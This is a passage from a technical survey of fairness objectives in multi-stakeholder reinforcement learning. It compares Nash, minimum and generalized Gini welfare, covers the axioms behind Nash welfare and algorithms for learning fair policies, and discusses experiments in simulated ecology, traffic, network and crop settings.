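The $\alpha$-fair welfare function with $\alpha = 1-p$ ranks policies the same way as the power mean. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the sum, $\alpha=1$ gives Nash welfare, and the limit as $\alpha$ grows gives minimum welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses $\alpha$ for the quantity called $p$ here, so in that paper $\alpha=0$ gives Nash welfare.

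Moulin's textbook chapter *Cardinal Welfarism* derives this family from three requirements on continuous rankings. First, a stakeholder whose return is the same under two policies should not affect the choice between them, so the objective must be a sum $\sum_i g(V_i)$ for some increasing function $g$. Second, changing everyone's unit by the same factor should not change the ranking, which leaves only powers and the logarithm. Third, the transfer principle rules out powers above 1. For example, the sum of squares falls from 163 to 139 when (9, 9, 1) becomes (9, 7, 3), so maximising it would promote inequality.

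Generalized Gini welfare is outside the family because its weights depend on rank. Suppose two stakeholders can get either (9, 9) or (2, 20), and a third gets the same return in both cases. With weights 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, (9, 9) scores higher if the third stakeholder gets 1, but (2, 20) scores higher if the third gets 30.

### Four axioms that leave only Nash welfare

Mandal and Gan built on Nakamura and Kaneko's *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (1979) to adapt four axioms from economics to reinforcement learning. Two of the axioms are Pareto optimality (efficiency) and anonymity (impartiality).

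The third axiom is continuity. If one policy's score lies between those of two others, some mixture of the other two policies' occupancy measures must match its score. The axiom mixes occupancy measures because returns are linear in them.

The fourth axiom has the long name "independence of irrelevant alternatives with neutrality". It says that the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each stakeholder's returns under them. Formally, if

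$$\frac{V^{\pi_1}(r_i)}{V^{\pi_2}(r_i)} = \frac{V^{\tilde\pi_1}(\tilde r_i)}{V^{\tilde\pi_2}(\tilde r_i)} \quad \text{for every } i,$$

then $\pi_1$ scores at least as high as $\pi_2$ under the rewards $r$ exactly when $\tilde\pi_1$ scores at least as high as $\tilde\pi_2$ under the rewards $\tilde r$.

A move from Q to P multiplies each farm's return by 1.8 and the fishery's by 0.25. These ratios are the same whether the operator records fish in tonnes or in units of 100 kg, so the axiom requires the ranking of P and Q to stay the same too. Nash welfare satisfies the axiom because it multiplies the ratios. Their product is $1.8 \times 1.8 \times 0.25 = 0.81$, which is below 1, so Nash welfare ranks Q higher. The sum and minimum welfare break the axiom, since their rankings of P and Q reverse when the unit changes. Mandal and Gan prove that generalized Gini welfare also breaks it, whatever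 its weights.

They prove that if every state offers at least four actions, any measure that satisfies all four axioms is an increasing function of Nash welfare, so it ranks policies in the same order.

### Why the product is the only answer

Suppose there are two stakeholders. Impartiality makes (4, 1) and (1, 4) equally good. Multiplying the first stakeholder's return by 4 in both pairs doesn't change the ratio between that stakeholder's two returns, so (16, 1) and (4, 4), which both have a product of 16, are also equally good. The same steps show that any pair of positive returns is as good as the pair of equal returns with the same product. Efficiency favors higher equal returns, so the pair with the larger product is better.

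The general proof begins with two lists of positive returns, $x$ and $y$. Mandal and Gan construct rewards so that always taking one action produces returns proportional to $x$, and always taking another produces returns proportional to $y$. The measure's ranking of these two policies then gives a ranking of the lists. By the ratio axiom, this ranking does not depend on which actions or other rewards they use.

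Next, they find a number $F(x)$ such that $x$ is exactly as good as giving $F(x)$ to everyone. They add one action that gives everyone a low return and one that gives everyone a high return, which is why the theorem needs four actions. Continuity guarantees that some mixture of the low and high returns is as good as $x$, and efficiency ensures that $F(x)$ is unique.

Multiplying stakeholder $i$'s return by a positive number $\delta_i$ in both lists does not change their order, by the ratio axiom. In terms of logarithms, this means that adding a constant to any stakeholder's entry in both lists changes nothing. An earlier result by the economist Dale Osborne shows that $F$ must then be an increasing function of

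$$\prod_i x_i^{c_i}$$

for some constants $c_i$. Impartiality makes the constants equal, which leaves the plain product.

### What each stakeholder keeps

Nash welfare also limits how much any stakeholder can lose. Mandal and Gan prove that with $n$ stakeholders, each one's return is at least $1/n$ of its return under the max-min policy, provided that some policy gives everyone a positive return. The proof uses the fact that moving a small distance from the best policy $\pi^*$ towards any other policy $\pi$ cannot raise Nash welfare. This gives

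$$\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{V^\pi(r_i)}{V^{\pi^*}(r_i)} \le n.$$

No term is negative, so none can exceed $n$. Since $\pi$ can be any policy, each stakeholder gets at least $1/n$ of the highest return that any policy could give it, which is a stronger result than the theorem states.

The argument holds only if the decision maker can mix policies. Without mixing, maximising Nash welfare would select (10, 10, 0.1) over (1, 1, 1), and the third stakeholder would get a tenth of its max-min return. If the two can be mixed, the Nash-optimal policy uses (10, 10, 0.1) about 70% of the time, and the third stakeholder gets 0.37 on average.

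Mixing also changes the best policy by product in the reservoir example. If the operator draws lots at the start of each season, following P with probability 11/21 and R otherwise, the average returns are about (6.86, 6.86, 2.67). Their product is 125, which is higher than Q's. The fishery receives 59% of its max-min return of 4.5 tonnes. The best policies under the other objectives in the table do not change.

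In any single season, though, the fishery gets either 1 tonne or 4.5. Fan and colleagues compute welfare for each episode and then take the average, so that a policy cannot count as fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average. If each policy produces the same amounts every season, a lottery's score under this rule is an average of the scores of P, Q and R, so Q is again the best choice, even when lotteries are allowed.

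The $1/n$ bound cannot be improved. Suppose one action gives three stakeholders (0.000001, 1, 1), and another gives each of them 0.01. The policy that maximizes Nash welfare takes the first action about two thirds of the time. It gives the first stakeholder about a third of the 0.01 they would get under the max-min policy, and gives the others about 0.67 each.

### When it makes sense to ignore units

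The ratio axiom suits returns that have no common unit of value. For example, a tonne of fish and a tonne of wheat may not be equally valuable to the people who produce them. The same problem arises when each stakeholder supplies its own reward function on its own scale.

Ignoring scales also removes one way to manipulate the result. In an example from Moulin, people share a radio and each likes only one station. Suppose six like the first station, three like the second and one likes the third, and each person gets 1 unit of return while their station is on. Maximising the sum plays the first station all the time, maximising the minimum plays each station a third of the time, and maximising Nash welfare plays them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

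The person who likes the third station could claim to enjoy it ten times as much. Maximising the sum would then play that station all the time. If the person instead claimed a tenth of the enjoyment, maximising the minimum would give the station 83% of the time. Neither claim affects the split under Nash welfare.

Where returns do share a meaningful unit, the axiom discards useful information. Weng's example is a traffic light that should keep waiting times low in every lane. A minute of waiting means the same in each lane, and if one lane's data were in seconds, an engineer would convert them. Generalized Gini welfare can use this common unit. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an extra unit for the worst-off stakeholder counts as much as six for the best-off, as long as the stakeholders' ranking stays the same. Designers can debate that ratio openly. Under Nash welfare, the value of an extra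 unit depends on how much a stakeholder already has. Under policy P, one more tonne for the fishery counts about nine times as much as one more for a farm.

Urgent need is another reason to reject the axiom. Under it, doubling one person's return makes up for halving another's, however little the second person has. Nash welfare is therefore the same for (1600, 0.01) as for (4, 4). If these are litres of drinking water per day, the first option leaves one person with almost nothing. Minimum welfare is higher for the equal split. Generalized Gini welfare can be higher for the unequal split, because a very large return can outweigh a small one. With weights of 0.9 on the smaller return and 0.1 on the larger, it is about 160 for the unequal split and 4 for the equal one.

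Mandal and Gan mention research on maternal and child health care that found that maximising the minimum gave better fairness guarantees. Moulin argues that the purpose of a decision should guide the choice of objective. If the radio stations broadcast news from the listeners' home towns, giving each station equal time seems right because everyone needs the news. If a rescuer can reach only one of several sinking boats, saving the most people seems right, which is what maximising the sum would do.

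### Zero and negative returns

The best policy under Nash welfare depends on where each stakeholder's zero is set, though not on the units. Suppose the fishery also catches 1 tonne at sea every season, whatever the reservoir's operator does. Counting this catch changes the returns to (9, 9, 2), (5, 5, 5) and (4.5, 4.5, 5.5), and Nash welfare is now highest for P instead of Q. The best policy under the sum is still P, because adding a constant to one stakeholder's return raises every policy's total equally. In ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed-length episodes, designers can likewise add a constant to every reward without changing the best policy, but under Nash welfare doing so can change it.

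Nash welfare is the product of the stakeholders' returns, so it is zero if any return is zero. Returns of (0, 100, 100) then score no better than (0, 0, 0), so Nash welfare fails the efficiency test at zero. The uniqueness proof excludes this case by assuming that all returns are positive. If every policy leaves at least one stakeholder with a zero return, all policies score zero and the objective cannot rank them.

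Negative returns cause worse problems for Nash welfare. The logarithm of a negative return is undefined, and two negative returns multiply to a positive number. For example, (−2, −3, 5) has a product of 30, so it ranks above (2, 3, 4), whose product is 24. Mandal and Gan rule out negative returns by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Designers can shift the returns to make them positive, but the size of the shift affects which outcome maximizes Nash welfare. Moulin illustrates this with the location of a public facility. Suppose one resident lives at kilometre 0 of a 10-kilometre road and another at kilometre 6, and both want the facility nearby. If each return is 10 minus the distance to the facility, Nash welfare is highest at kilometre 3. If each return is instead the distance saved compared with the worst location for that resident, it is highest at kilometre 5.

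Nakamura and Kaneko define the zero explicitly by assuming a reference outcome, the "origin", that is one of the worst for everyone. Nash bargaining takes a similar approach, with the objective $\prod_i (V_i - d_i)$, where $d_i$ is what stakeholder $i$ would get without an agreement. Adding the same constant to both $V_i$ and $d_i$ has no effect. For the reservoir, $d_i$ could be each business's production without any managed release of water. The parties would have to agree on these figures, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own, because a higher $d_i$ shifts the result in that stakeholder's favour.

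### An equal say in the decision

The objectives so far depend only on a policy's returns. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) argues that people also care about having a say. In its example, two children both prefer the front seat of a car to the back right, and the back right to the back left. One always sits in the back right, while the other alternates between the front and the back left. Their total enjoyment may be similar, but only one of them ever gets the front seat.

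In a bandit problem, the same actions are available every time and an action does not affect later situations. A policy for a bandit problem with $N$ stakeholders is procedurally fair if its action probabilities can be divided into $N$ equal shares, with each stakeholder's share going only to that stakeholder's favourite actions. A stakeholder's *decision share* is the total probability that the policy gives to that stakeholder's favourite actions. Maximising the product of the decision shares always produces a procedurally fair policy, which gives each stakeholder at least $1/N$ of its highest possible expected return.

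Both farms' favourite policy is P and the fishery's is R. If the reservoir's operator treats the three policies as actions and gives each stakeholder equal influence, it follows P two thirds of the time and R one third, with average returns of about (7.5, 7.5, 2.17). Only first choices matter, so changing the unit or zero point of a stakeholder's returns has no effect. But the operator never follows Q because it is nobody's favourite, even though it might be a good compromise.

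Giving stakeholders an equal say can greatly reduce one stakeholder's return while barely raising another's. In an example from Caiata and colleagues, the first action gives two stakeholders returns of (1, 0) and the second gives (0.99, 1). Always taking the second action maximises Nash welfare, but the first stakeholder never gets its favourite action. A procedurally fair policy takes each action half the time, which raises the first stakeholder's average return from 0.99 to 0.995 and halves the second's from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value representation for its own sake. They also prove that procedural fairness is sometimes incompatible with maximising the sum of returns, and sometimes with making returns as equal as possible.

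*Policy Aggregation* (2024) also uses rankings instead of the size of returns, but it applies voting rules to whole policies. One such rule, the Borda count, gives each option points based on its position in each voter's ranking, so a widely acceptable second choice can win. Voting does not rule out manipulation either. A classic theorem shows that under any reasonable voting rule, some voters can gain by misreporting their preferences, and the paper conjectures that a similar result holds for policies.

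## Training a policy on a welfare objective

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a recursion in which the value of a state is the reward at this step plus the value of the next state. This works because a return is a sum of rewards, so the best way to continue does not depend on the rewards already collected. Welfare is usually a nonlinear function of the stakeholders' returns, and *gTLO* (2022) points out that nonlinear functions are not additive in this way.

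*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which two stakeholders have received 10 and 0 so far, and the last action can add either (0, 10) or (5, 5). Under generalized Gini welfare with weights 0.8 and 0.2, these rewards alone score 2 and 5, so a recursion would pick (5, 5). But the totals would be (10, 10) or (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so (0, 10) is better. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty as inconsistency over time, meaning that a policy that is best from the start of an episode may not look best from a later state.

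### Averaging returns or averaging welfare

Returns vary by chance, so designers must also decide what to average. Suppose policy A gives two stakeholders returns of (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability, and policy B always gives them (4, 4).

| Objective | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare of expected returns | 5 × 5 = 25 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Expected Nash welfare | 0 | 16 |

Siddique and colleagues' 2020 paper uses the welfare of expected returns. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that maximising expected welfare cannot guarantee fair treatment. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) gives a more practical reason for using the welfare of expected returns. Designers normally choose a nonlinear function to combine final expected values, so the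 function generally makes sense only when applied to those values.

Maximising the welfare of expected returns also works better for indivisible goods. If a clinic has one dose of a medicine for two patients, a coin toss gives each an expected return of 0.5, and always choosing the same patient gives them 1 and 0. The Nash welfare of expected returns is 0.25 for the coin toss and 0 for the fixed choice. Expected Nash welfare is 0 for both, because one patient goes without in every outcome.

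Fan and colleagues average welfare over episodes to rule out policies like A. Their case is strongest when people have to live with the result of one episode. If each episode's returns are a year's food, policy A leaves one person with nothing every year, and it does not help that person that the other was equally likely to go hungry.

The choice of formula also affects expected welfare. The product of returns, its square root and its logarithm all rank fixed pairs of returns in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose one policy gives an even chance of returns (1, 1) or (9, 9), and another always gives (5, 5). The expected product is 41 for the gamble and 25 for the certain outcome. The expected square root is 5 for both, and the expected logarithm is higher for the certain outcome. A designer who uses expected Nash welfare must therefore choose how much risk to accept.

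Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, combine the two approaches in one objective:

$$G\bigl(\mathbb{E}[F(R)]\bigr).$$

The function $F$ transforms the returns $R$ of each episode, and $G$ combines the averages of the transformed returns. For example, $F$ could take the square root of each stakeholder's return, and $G$ could multiply the averages. Policy A would then be as good as a guaranteed return of 2.5 for each stakeholder, compared with 5 under the Nash welfare of expected returns and 0 under expected Nash welfare.

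### When a policy needs chance or memory

A policy that maximises the welfare of expected returns may have to be random. If the only choices give two stakeholders returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), tossing a coin between the first two gives each an expected return of 5, and no single choice gives both that much. Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove that in discounted problems some policy based only on the current state is optimal, because a policy without memory can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy with memory and so earn the same expected returns. In episodes of fixed length, the policy must also depend on the current step.

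To maximize expected welfare, a policy needs to remember the totals so far, but it doesn't need to randomize, because once it knows those totals, the average result of a random choice can't be better than the best option. Fan and colleagues give an example of how much memory can matter. One of $n$ stakeholders, chosen at random, first receives one unit, and the policy then gives one unit to everyone except a person it selects. A policy with memory leaves out the person who already has a unit, so everyone ends with 1. A policy without memory selects that person with probability $1/n$. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing, which makes the Nash welfare zero. With ten stakeholders, the expected Nash welfare is therefore 0.1 without memory and 1 with it.

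In this example, memory doesn't help if the objective is the welfare of expected returns, because leaving out a person at random already gives everyone an expected return of $1/n + (n-1)/n = 1$. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* nevertheless uses the welfare of expected returns to argue for policies with memory. Its proposition shows only that policies with memory do at least as well as those without, which is compatible with the 2020 result.

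### Planning with a known model

If the designers know the transitions and rewards, they can maximise the welfare of expected returns directly over occupancy measures. Each stakeholder's expected return is linear in the occupancy measure $q$. Minimum welfare therefore leads to a linear program with one extra variable $v$:

$$\max_{q,\,v}\ v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_i(s,a) \ge v \ \text{ for every stakeholder } i.$$

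Generalized Gini welfare equals the lowest weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns over all ways of assigning the weights to the stakeholders. Mandal and Gan use one constraint for each assignment, so there are $n!$ constraints, or about 3.6 million for ten stakeholders. For Nash welfare, the planner maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns. This is no longer a linear program, but the objective is concave, so any local optimum is also global.

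To maximize expected welfare, the planner adds the reward totals so far, $R$, to the state, as in the doughnut example. It then replaces each action's reward, $r$, with the resulting increase in welfare, $W(R+r) - W(R)$. These increases add up to the final welfare minus a constant, so the ordinary recursion works again.

The drawback is a much larger state space. If five stakeholders can each receive 0 or 1 at each of 20 steps, there are up to $21^5$, or about 4.1 million, combinations of totals for every original state. Fan and colleagues prove that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable in general, because unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the best expected Nash welfare in every problem. They consider handing out indivisible items one by one, so that each policy corresponds to a way of dividing the items. Finding a division with nearly the highest Nash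 welfare is already hard, even without randomness.

AETDICE uses both techniques, first adding the totals to the state to handle $F$, then optimising over occupancy measures to handle $G$. It learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and penalises policies whose occupancy measure differs greatly from the recorded one, because the episodes contain little evidence about unfamiliar behaviour.

### Learning the model while being optimistic

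Mandal and Gan study a learner that is given the rewards but not the transition probabilities, and whose objective is to maximise the welfare of expected returns. Before each episode, it estimates the transition probabilities by counting. Among all models close enough to those estimates, it picks the combination of model and policy with the highest welfare, then follows that policy for one episode and updates its counts. If the welfare is lower than the model predicted, the new data help to rule that model out.

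The table gives their results for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $n$ stakeholders. The upper bounds hold with high probability and omit logarithmic factors. For every learner, there is some problem where its regret is at least the lower bound, up to a constant factor.

| Objective | Upper bound on total regret | Lower bound | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum welfare | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | Polynomial |
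| Generalized Gini welfare | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $\sqrt{HSAK}$ | Exponential in $n$ |
| Nash welfare | $nH^{n+1}S\sqrt{AK}$ | $n(H/2)^n\sqrt{SAK}$ | Polynomial |

The Nash bound is much larger because an error in one stakeholder's return is multiplied by everyone else's returns. If three stakeholders can each receive up to 10, an error of 1 in one return can change the product by up to 100. With $n$ stakeholders and returns of up to $H$, the change can be as large as $H^{n-1}$. Mandal and Gan bound each stakeholder's total error by $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ and add these errors across all $n$ stakeholders, which gives the bound in the table.

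Much of this growth comes from the scale of Nash welfare, which can be as high as $H^n$. Dividing the bound by this maximum leaves $nHS\sqrt{AK}$. Dividing the bound for minimum welfare by its maximum, $H$, leaves $HS\sqrt{AK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $n$.

But the best policy may fall far short of the maximum. If it gives everyone a return of $H/2$, its Nash welfare is only $(H/2)^n$, and dividing the upper bound by this gives $2^n nHS\sqrt{AK}$. For ten stakeholders, $2^n$ is 1,024. In the problems that Mandal and Gan use to prove the lower bound, the best policy achieves roughly $(H/2)^n$, and dividing the lower bound by this leaves $n\sqrt{SAK}$, with no exponential factor. Their results therefore do not settle whether learning to maximise Nash welfare is exponentially hard when regret is measured relative to the best achievable welfare.

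### Max-min as a game

A learner can also find a max-min policy through a game like the one used for constraints. One player chooses a policy to maximise a weighted sum of the stakeholders' returns. The other lowers that sum by putting more weight on stakeholders whose returns are low, and these weights take the place of the Lagrange multiplier.

With the earlier choices (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) and starting weights of one half each, the first two choices both score 5. If the policy player picks (10, 0), the second stakeholder gets nothing, so the other player raises that stakeholder's weight, for example to 0.6. Now (0, 10) scores 6 and the other choices score 4, so the policy player switches. The policy player keeps switching between these two choices as the weights change, and on average each stakeholder receives about 5, the max-min value.

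No single policy in this sequence is fair, even if the learner has found exactly the right weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a policy that is optimal for the right weights can leave one stakeholder with nothing. The max-min policy in that example chooses at random between two actions. The paper adds a regularisation term to the problem so that the solution gives the right policy as well as the right value.

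In Mandal and Gan's version of the game, the policy player uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that can handle rewards that change every episode, because its reward changes whenever the weights do. Their regret bound is $HS\sqrt{AK}$, lower than before by a factor of $H$, provided that there are not too many stakeholders relative to states and actions. The bound applies to a weaker kind of regret, which sums each stakeholder's returns over all episodes before taking the minimum. A learner that alternates between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 10) for 100 episodes has no regret on this measure, since each stakeholder ends with 500. The stricter measure takes the minimum within each episode, which is always 0 for this learner. Mandal and Gan recommend the weaker measure when the same stakeholders take part throughout and care about their total returns.

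### Gradients for neural networks

A neural network can learn to maximise the welfare of expected returns through a policy gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla W(V_1,\dots,V_n) = \sum_i \frac{\partial W}{\partial V_i}\,\nabla V_i,$$

so the gradient of welfare is a weighted sum of the stakeholders' own gradients. For the logarithm of Nash welfare, the weight on stakeholder $i$ is $1/V_i$. With returns of 8 and 2, the weights are 1/8 and 1/2. An update that adds 1 to the higher return and takes 0.2 from the lower one changes the objective by about $0.125 - 0.1 = 0.025$, so it is worth making. If it took 0.3 instead, it would lower welfare. The weights must be recalculated as the returns change, and they become very large near zero. A stakeholder with a return of 0.01 has a weight of 100, so a small estimation error there can dominate an update.

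In *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) apply the same idea to concave functions of the occupancy measure. They treat the derivative of the objective as a reward that changes whenever the policy does. In the example, this reward is $r_1/8 + r_2/2$. They prove that their most efficient algorithm needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ episodes to come within $\epsilon$ of the best result, apart from an error that depends on the type of policy. The proof requires the objective to be a sum of separate functions, one for each step, so it does not directly cover the welfare of total returns.

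Siddique and colleagues (2020) apply the weighted gradient to PPO and to advantage actor-critic (A2C), a related policy-gradient method without PPO's clipping. The value network outputs one estimate per stakeholder. The algorithm sorts the stakeholders by estimated return and gives the largest Gini weight to the worst-off stakeholder's gradient.

These weights change abruptly when two stakeholders swap ranks. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and returns of 4.9 and 5.1, the first stakeholder's gradient counts four times as much as the second's. If an update changes the returns to 5.1 and 4.9, the second's gradient counts four times as much as the first's. The same update hardly changes the logarithmic weights, which move from about 0.204 and 0.196 to 0.196 and 0.204.

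The jump matters because the best policy often makes returns equal. Suppose a policy chooses (10, 0) with probability $x$ and (0, 10) otherwise. The slope of Gini welfare is $+6$ at $x=0.49$ and $-6$ at $x=0.51$. It is just as steep near the best policy as far from it, so updates of a fixed size will keep overshooting. The slope of log Nash welfare is 0.08 at $x=0.49$ and falls to zero as $x$ approaches one half.

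In the 2020 paper, Siddique and colleagues also adapt a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. Their version learns a separate value for each stakeholder and picks the next action by Gini welfare. They acknowledge that it averages welfare instead of returns, so it optimises only a lower bound on their objective. It also cannot learn the random policies that the objective sometimes requires.

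### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues developed an algorithm for expected welfare that keeps a table instead of training a neural network. For each state and action, the table holds a vector $Q(s,a)$ with an estimate of every stakeholder's future return. The algorithm also tracks the rewards received so far, $R$, and after $c$ steps it usually chooses the action that maximises

$$W\bigl(R + \gamma^c Q(s,a)\bigr).$$

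Suppose two stakeholders have received 8 and 2, there is no discounting, and the two available actions would give future returns of (3, 1) and (1, 2). The totals would be (11, 3) and (9, 4), with products of 33 and 36, so the algorithm chooses the second action. If it considered only future returns, the products would be 3 and 2, and it would choose the first.

However, the algorithm updates the table as if later choices will depend only on future returns. The table therefore describes a policy that ignores past returns, which the actual policy uses. Fan and colleagues treat the entries as rough lower estimates of what is achievable and do not guarantee that the resulting policy is optimal. The algorithm also makes the same choices whether $W$ is the product of returns, its root or its logarithm. Since these formulas can rank gambles differently, the same policy cannot always be best for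 all three.

Fan and colleagues' proof that the table converges has a step that fails when two actions are nearly tied. That step requires every update to bring two different tables closer together. Suppose one table gives two actions future returns of (4, 1) and (1, 3.99), and another gives (4, 1) and (1, 4.01). The tables differ by only 0.02, but the algorithm selects (4, 1) from the first and (1, 4.01) from the second. With little discounting, the updated entries then differ by about 3. The algorithm may still converge in practice.

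One experiment compared welfare Q-learning with three alternatives over 50 runs: the best fixed weighted sum, a policy that switches between stakeholders at the best fixed interval, and a policy that uses the learned table but ignores past rewards. In one simulator, a taxi carries one passenger at a time along several routes, and each route counts as a stakeholder. Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward there. The weighted sum had the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favoured the shortest routes. Switching every 227 steps came close to welfare Q-learning, but finding that interval took a separate search. Welfare Q-learning also took longer to converge when there were more routes.

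In the other simulator, an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random places. Welfare Q-learning again had the highest Nash welfare, while the policy trained on the weighted sum largely ignored swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, the weighted-sum policy collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash welfare policy kept roughly the same balance, as expected, since that objective does not depend on units.

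### One network for many weightings

All these methods require retraining if the designers change the welfare weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* avoids this by training one network that takes both the state and the weights as input. It builds on *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019), which trained such a network for ordinary weighted sums. During training, the algorithm samples many weightings and reuses each recorded experience with several of them. The new paper replaces the weighted sum with generalized Gini welfare and tests three versions. F-MDQ uses only the current state, FN-MDQ adds past rewards, and FNS-MDQ also randomizes its choices.

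The paper argues that the search can be limited to policies that are best for some weighted sum, but this is true only if the search includes random mixtures of those policies. Suppose the choices are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No weighted sum makes (4, 4) the best, since one of the others always scores at least 5. With Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1, however, (4, 4) scores 4 and the others score 1. A coin toss between the others gives expected returns of (5, 5), which scores 5, higher than all three. However, F-MDQ and FN-MDQ pick actions deterministically.

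The experiments simulated two interacting species, resource gathering on a grid, and web advertising for seven products, with five runs per method. The new methods had higher Gini welfare than three existing methods in all three simulators. FNS-MDQ did best in the species and resource simulators, although it distributed resources less evenly than the other two versions in the resource simulator.

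The paper also reports hypervolume, which measures the range of good trade-offs that a set of policies covers. In the resource simulator, it was 2.44 million for FNS-MDQ and 1.75 million for the method of Yang and colleagues. In the advertising simulator, it was 10.6 billion for both methods, with a large spread between runs.

The researchers also tested weightings that the network had not seen in training: (0.1, 0.9), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). The new methods kept the two species more balanced than the older network did. But generalized Gini welfare assigns weights by rank, so (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) describe the same objective once sorted. Users can therefore choose how much inequality to accept but not which stakeholder to favour. The method also works only with a limited set of distinct actions.

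### Adjusting a trained policy

Siddique and colleagues (2026) leave an existing policy unchanged and adjust its action probabilities while it is in use. They first record episodes of the policy with some random actions mixed in. From these they train a second network, QFair, to predict how much each action will add to welfare, given the state and the totals so far. The adjusted policy is

$$\pi'(a \mid s,R) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\lambda \bar Q(s,R,a)},$$

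where $\bar Q$ is the prediction, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across actions. The setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the adjustment. If a policy chooses between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the rescaled scores are $-1$ and $+1$, then $\lambda = 1$ changes the probabilities to 35% and 65%.

The formula comes from maximising the predicted gain in welfare while limiting how far the new policy can move from the old one. But with two actions, the rescaled scores are always $-1$ and $+1$ unless the predictions are equal, so a trivial difference in welfare has as much influence as a large one. The paper argues for the welfare of expected returns as the objective, but QFair learns from the increase in welfare within each episode, so it targets expected welfare instead.

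In the species simulator, the adjusted policies produced the most equal populations and the highest minimum populations. Their welfare was often as high as that of policies trained on Gini welfare from the start, and sometimes higher. The results were very different in a second simulator, which had four crops that grow back at different speeds. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Algorithm | Measure | Original policy | Adjusted with QFair | Trained on Gini welfare |
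|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Total | 700 | 804 | 483 |
| PPO | Lowest crop | 0.01 | 0.03 | 52 |
| A2C | Total | 600 | 695 | 614 |
| A2C | Lowest crop | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| DQN | Total | 530 | 639 | 619 |
| DQN | Lowest crop | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The adjusted policies had higher total returns and slightly more equal returns across crops, but the worst-off crop still received almost nothing. Siddique and colleagues nevertheless describe these policies as both fair and efficient. Only PPO trained on Gini welfare gave the worst-off crop a substantial return, and that policy had the lowest total. Training A2C or DQN on Gini welfare did not help that crop.

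The original policies probably explain much of this result. They collected one crop almost exclusively, so QFair had little data about the others. Multiplying an action's probability also has little effect if the original policy almost never takes that action. With two actions and $\lambda = 1$, a probability of 0.1% rises to only about 0.7%.

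## What policies trained on welfare objectives do

In the crop simulator, protecting the worst-off crop greatly reduced total return. The reduction was smaller in other experiments, and in some of them the fairer policy had the higher total return.

### Otters, traffic and bandwidth

Siddique and colleagues (2020) trained DQN, A2C and PPO on the average return and then on generalized Gini welfare. Each Gini weight was half the one before it, so with two stakeholders the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. They used three simulators, with 50 runs per method in the first two and 20 in the third.

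The first simulator models sea otters and northern abalone, a shellfish that otters eat. The policy can introduce otters, control their numbers, act against abalone poaching, split its effort between control and anti-poaching, or do nothing. Each species is a stakeholder whose reward is its population density, rescaled to make the two comparable. Training on Gini welfare raised the density of the worse-off species but lowered the total with every algorithm.

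The paper shows the size of these changes only in plots, but the weights limit how far the total can fall. Suppose the worse-off species gains $g$ and the better-off one loses $l$. Gini welfare rises only if $\tfrac23 g > \tfrac13 l$, so $l$ must be less than $2g$ and the total falls by less than $g$. Siddique and colleagues also tried weights of 10/11 and 1/11, under which the total could fall by up to $9g$, and drew similar conclusions from both sets.

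The second simulator is a road junction where the stakeholders are the four approaching roads. Training on Gini welfare spread the waiting more evenly than training on the average return, but made average waits longer. PPO trained on Gini welfare had the highest welfare of any method and still kept waits low on every road. By the end of training, even the fair controllers had shorter average waits than a fixed cycle of lights with optimised timing. Siddique and colleagues call the price of fairness limited here but give no percentage. When they varied the traffic over the day, PPO trained on Gini welfare again had longer average waits than ordinary PPO but much higher welfare.

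In the third simulator, 16 computers share a network, and each one's reward is its bandwidth minus a penalty for congestion. Gini welfare gives the worst-off computer about half of the total weight and the best-off 1/65,535. A2C and PPO trained on Gini welfare shared bandwidth more evenly than the standard versions did, but with a lower average. A fixed rule that gave every computer the maximum bandwidth had the lowest welfare, although it treated them all identically.

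Deterministic policies did well only in the simplest task. DQN trained on Gini welfare scored well in the species simulator but did worse than the randomized policies at the junction. Siddique and colleagues suggest that random choices are more useful at the junction because the controller observes only part of the traffic.

### Learning fair weights from a fixed dataset

These policies learned by trial and error, which is too risky in settings such as medicine. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, instead train a policy on a fixed set of recorded decisions. Like AETDICE, their algorithm penalises departures from the data. It maximises

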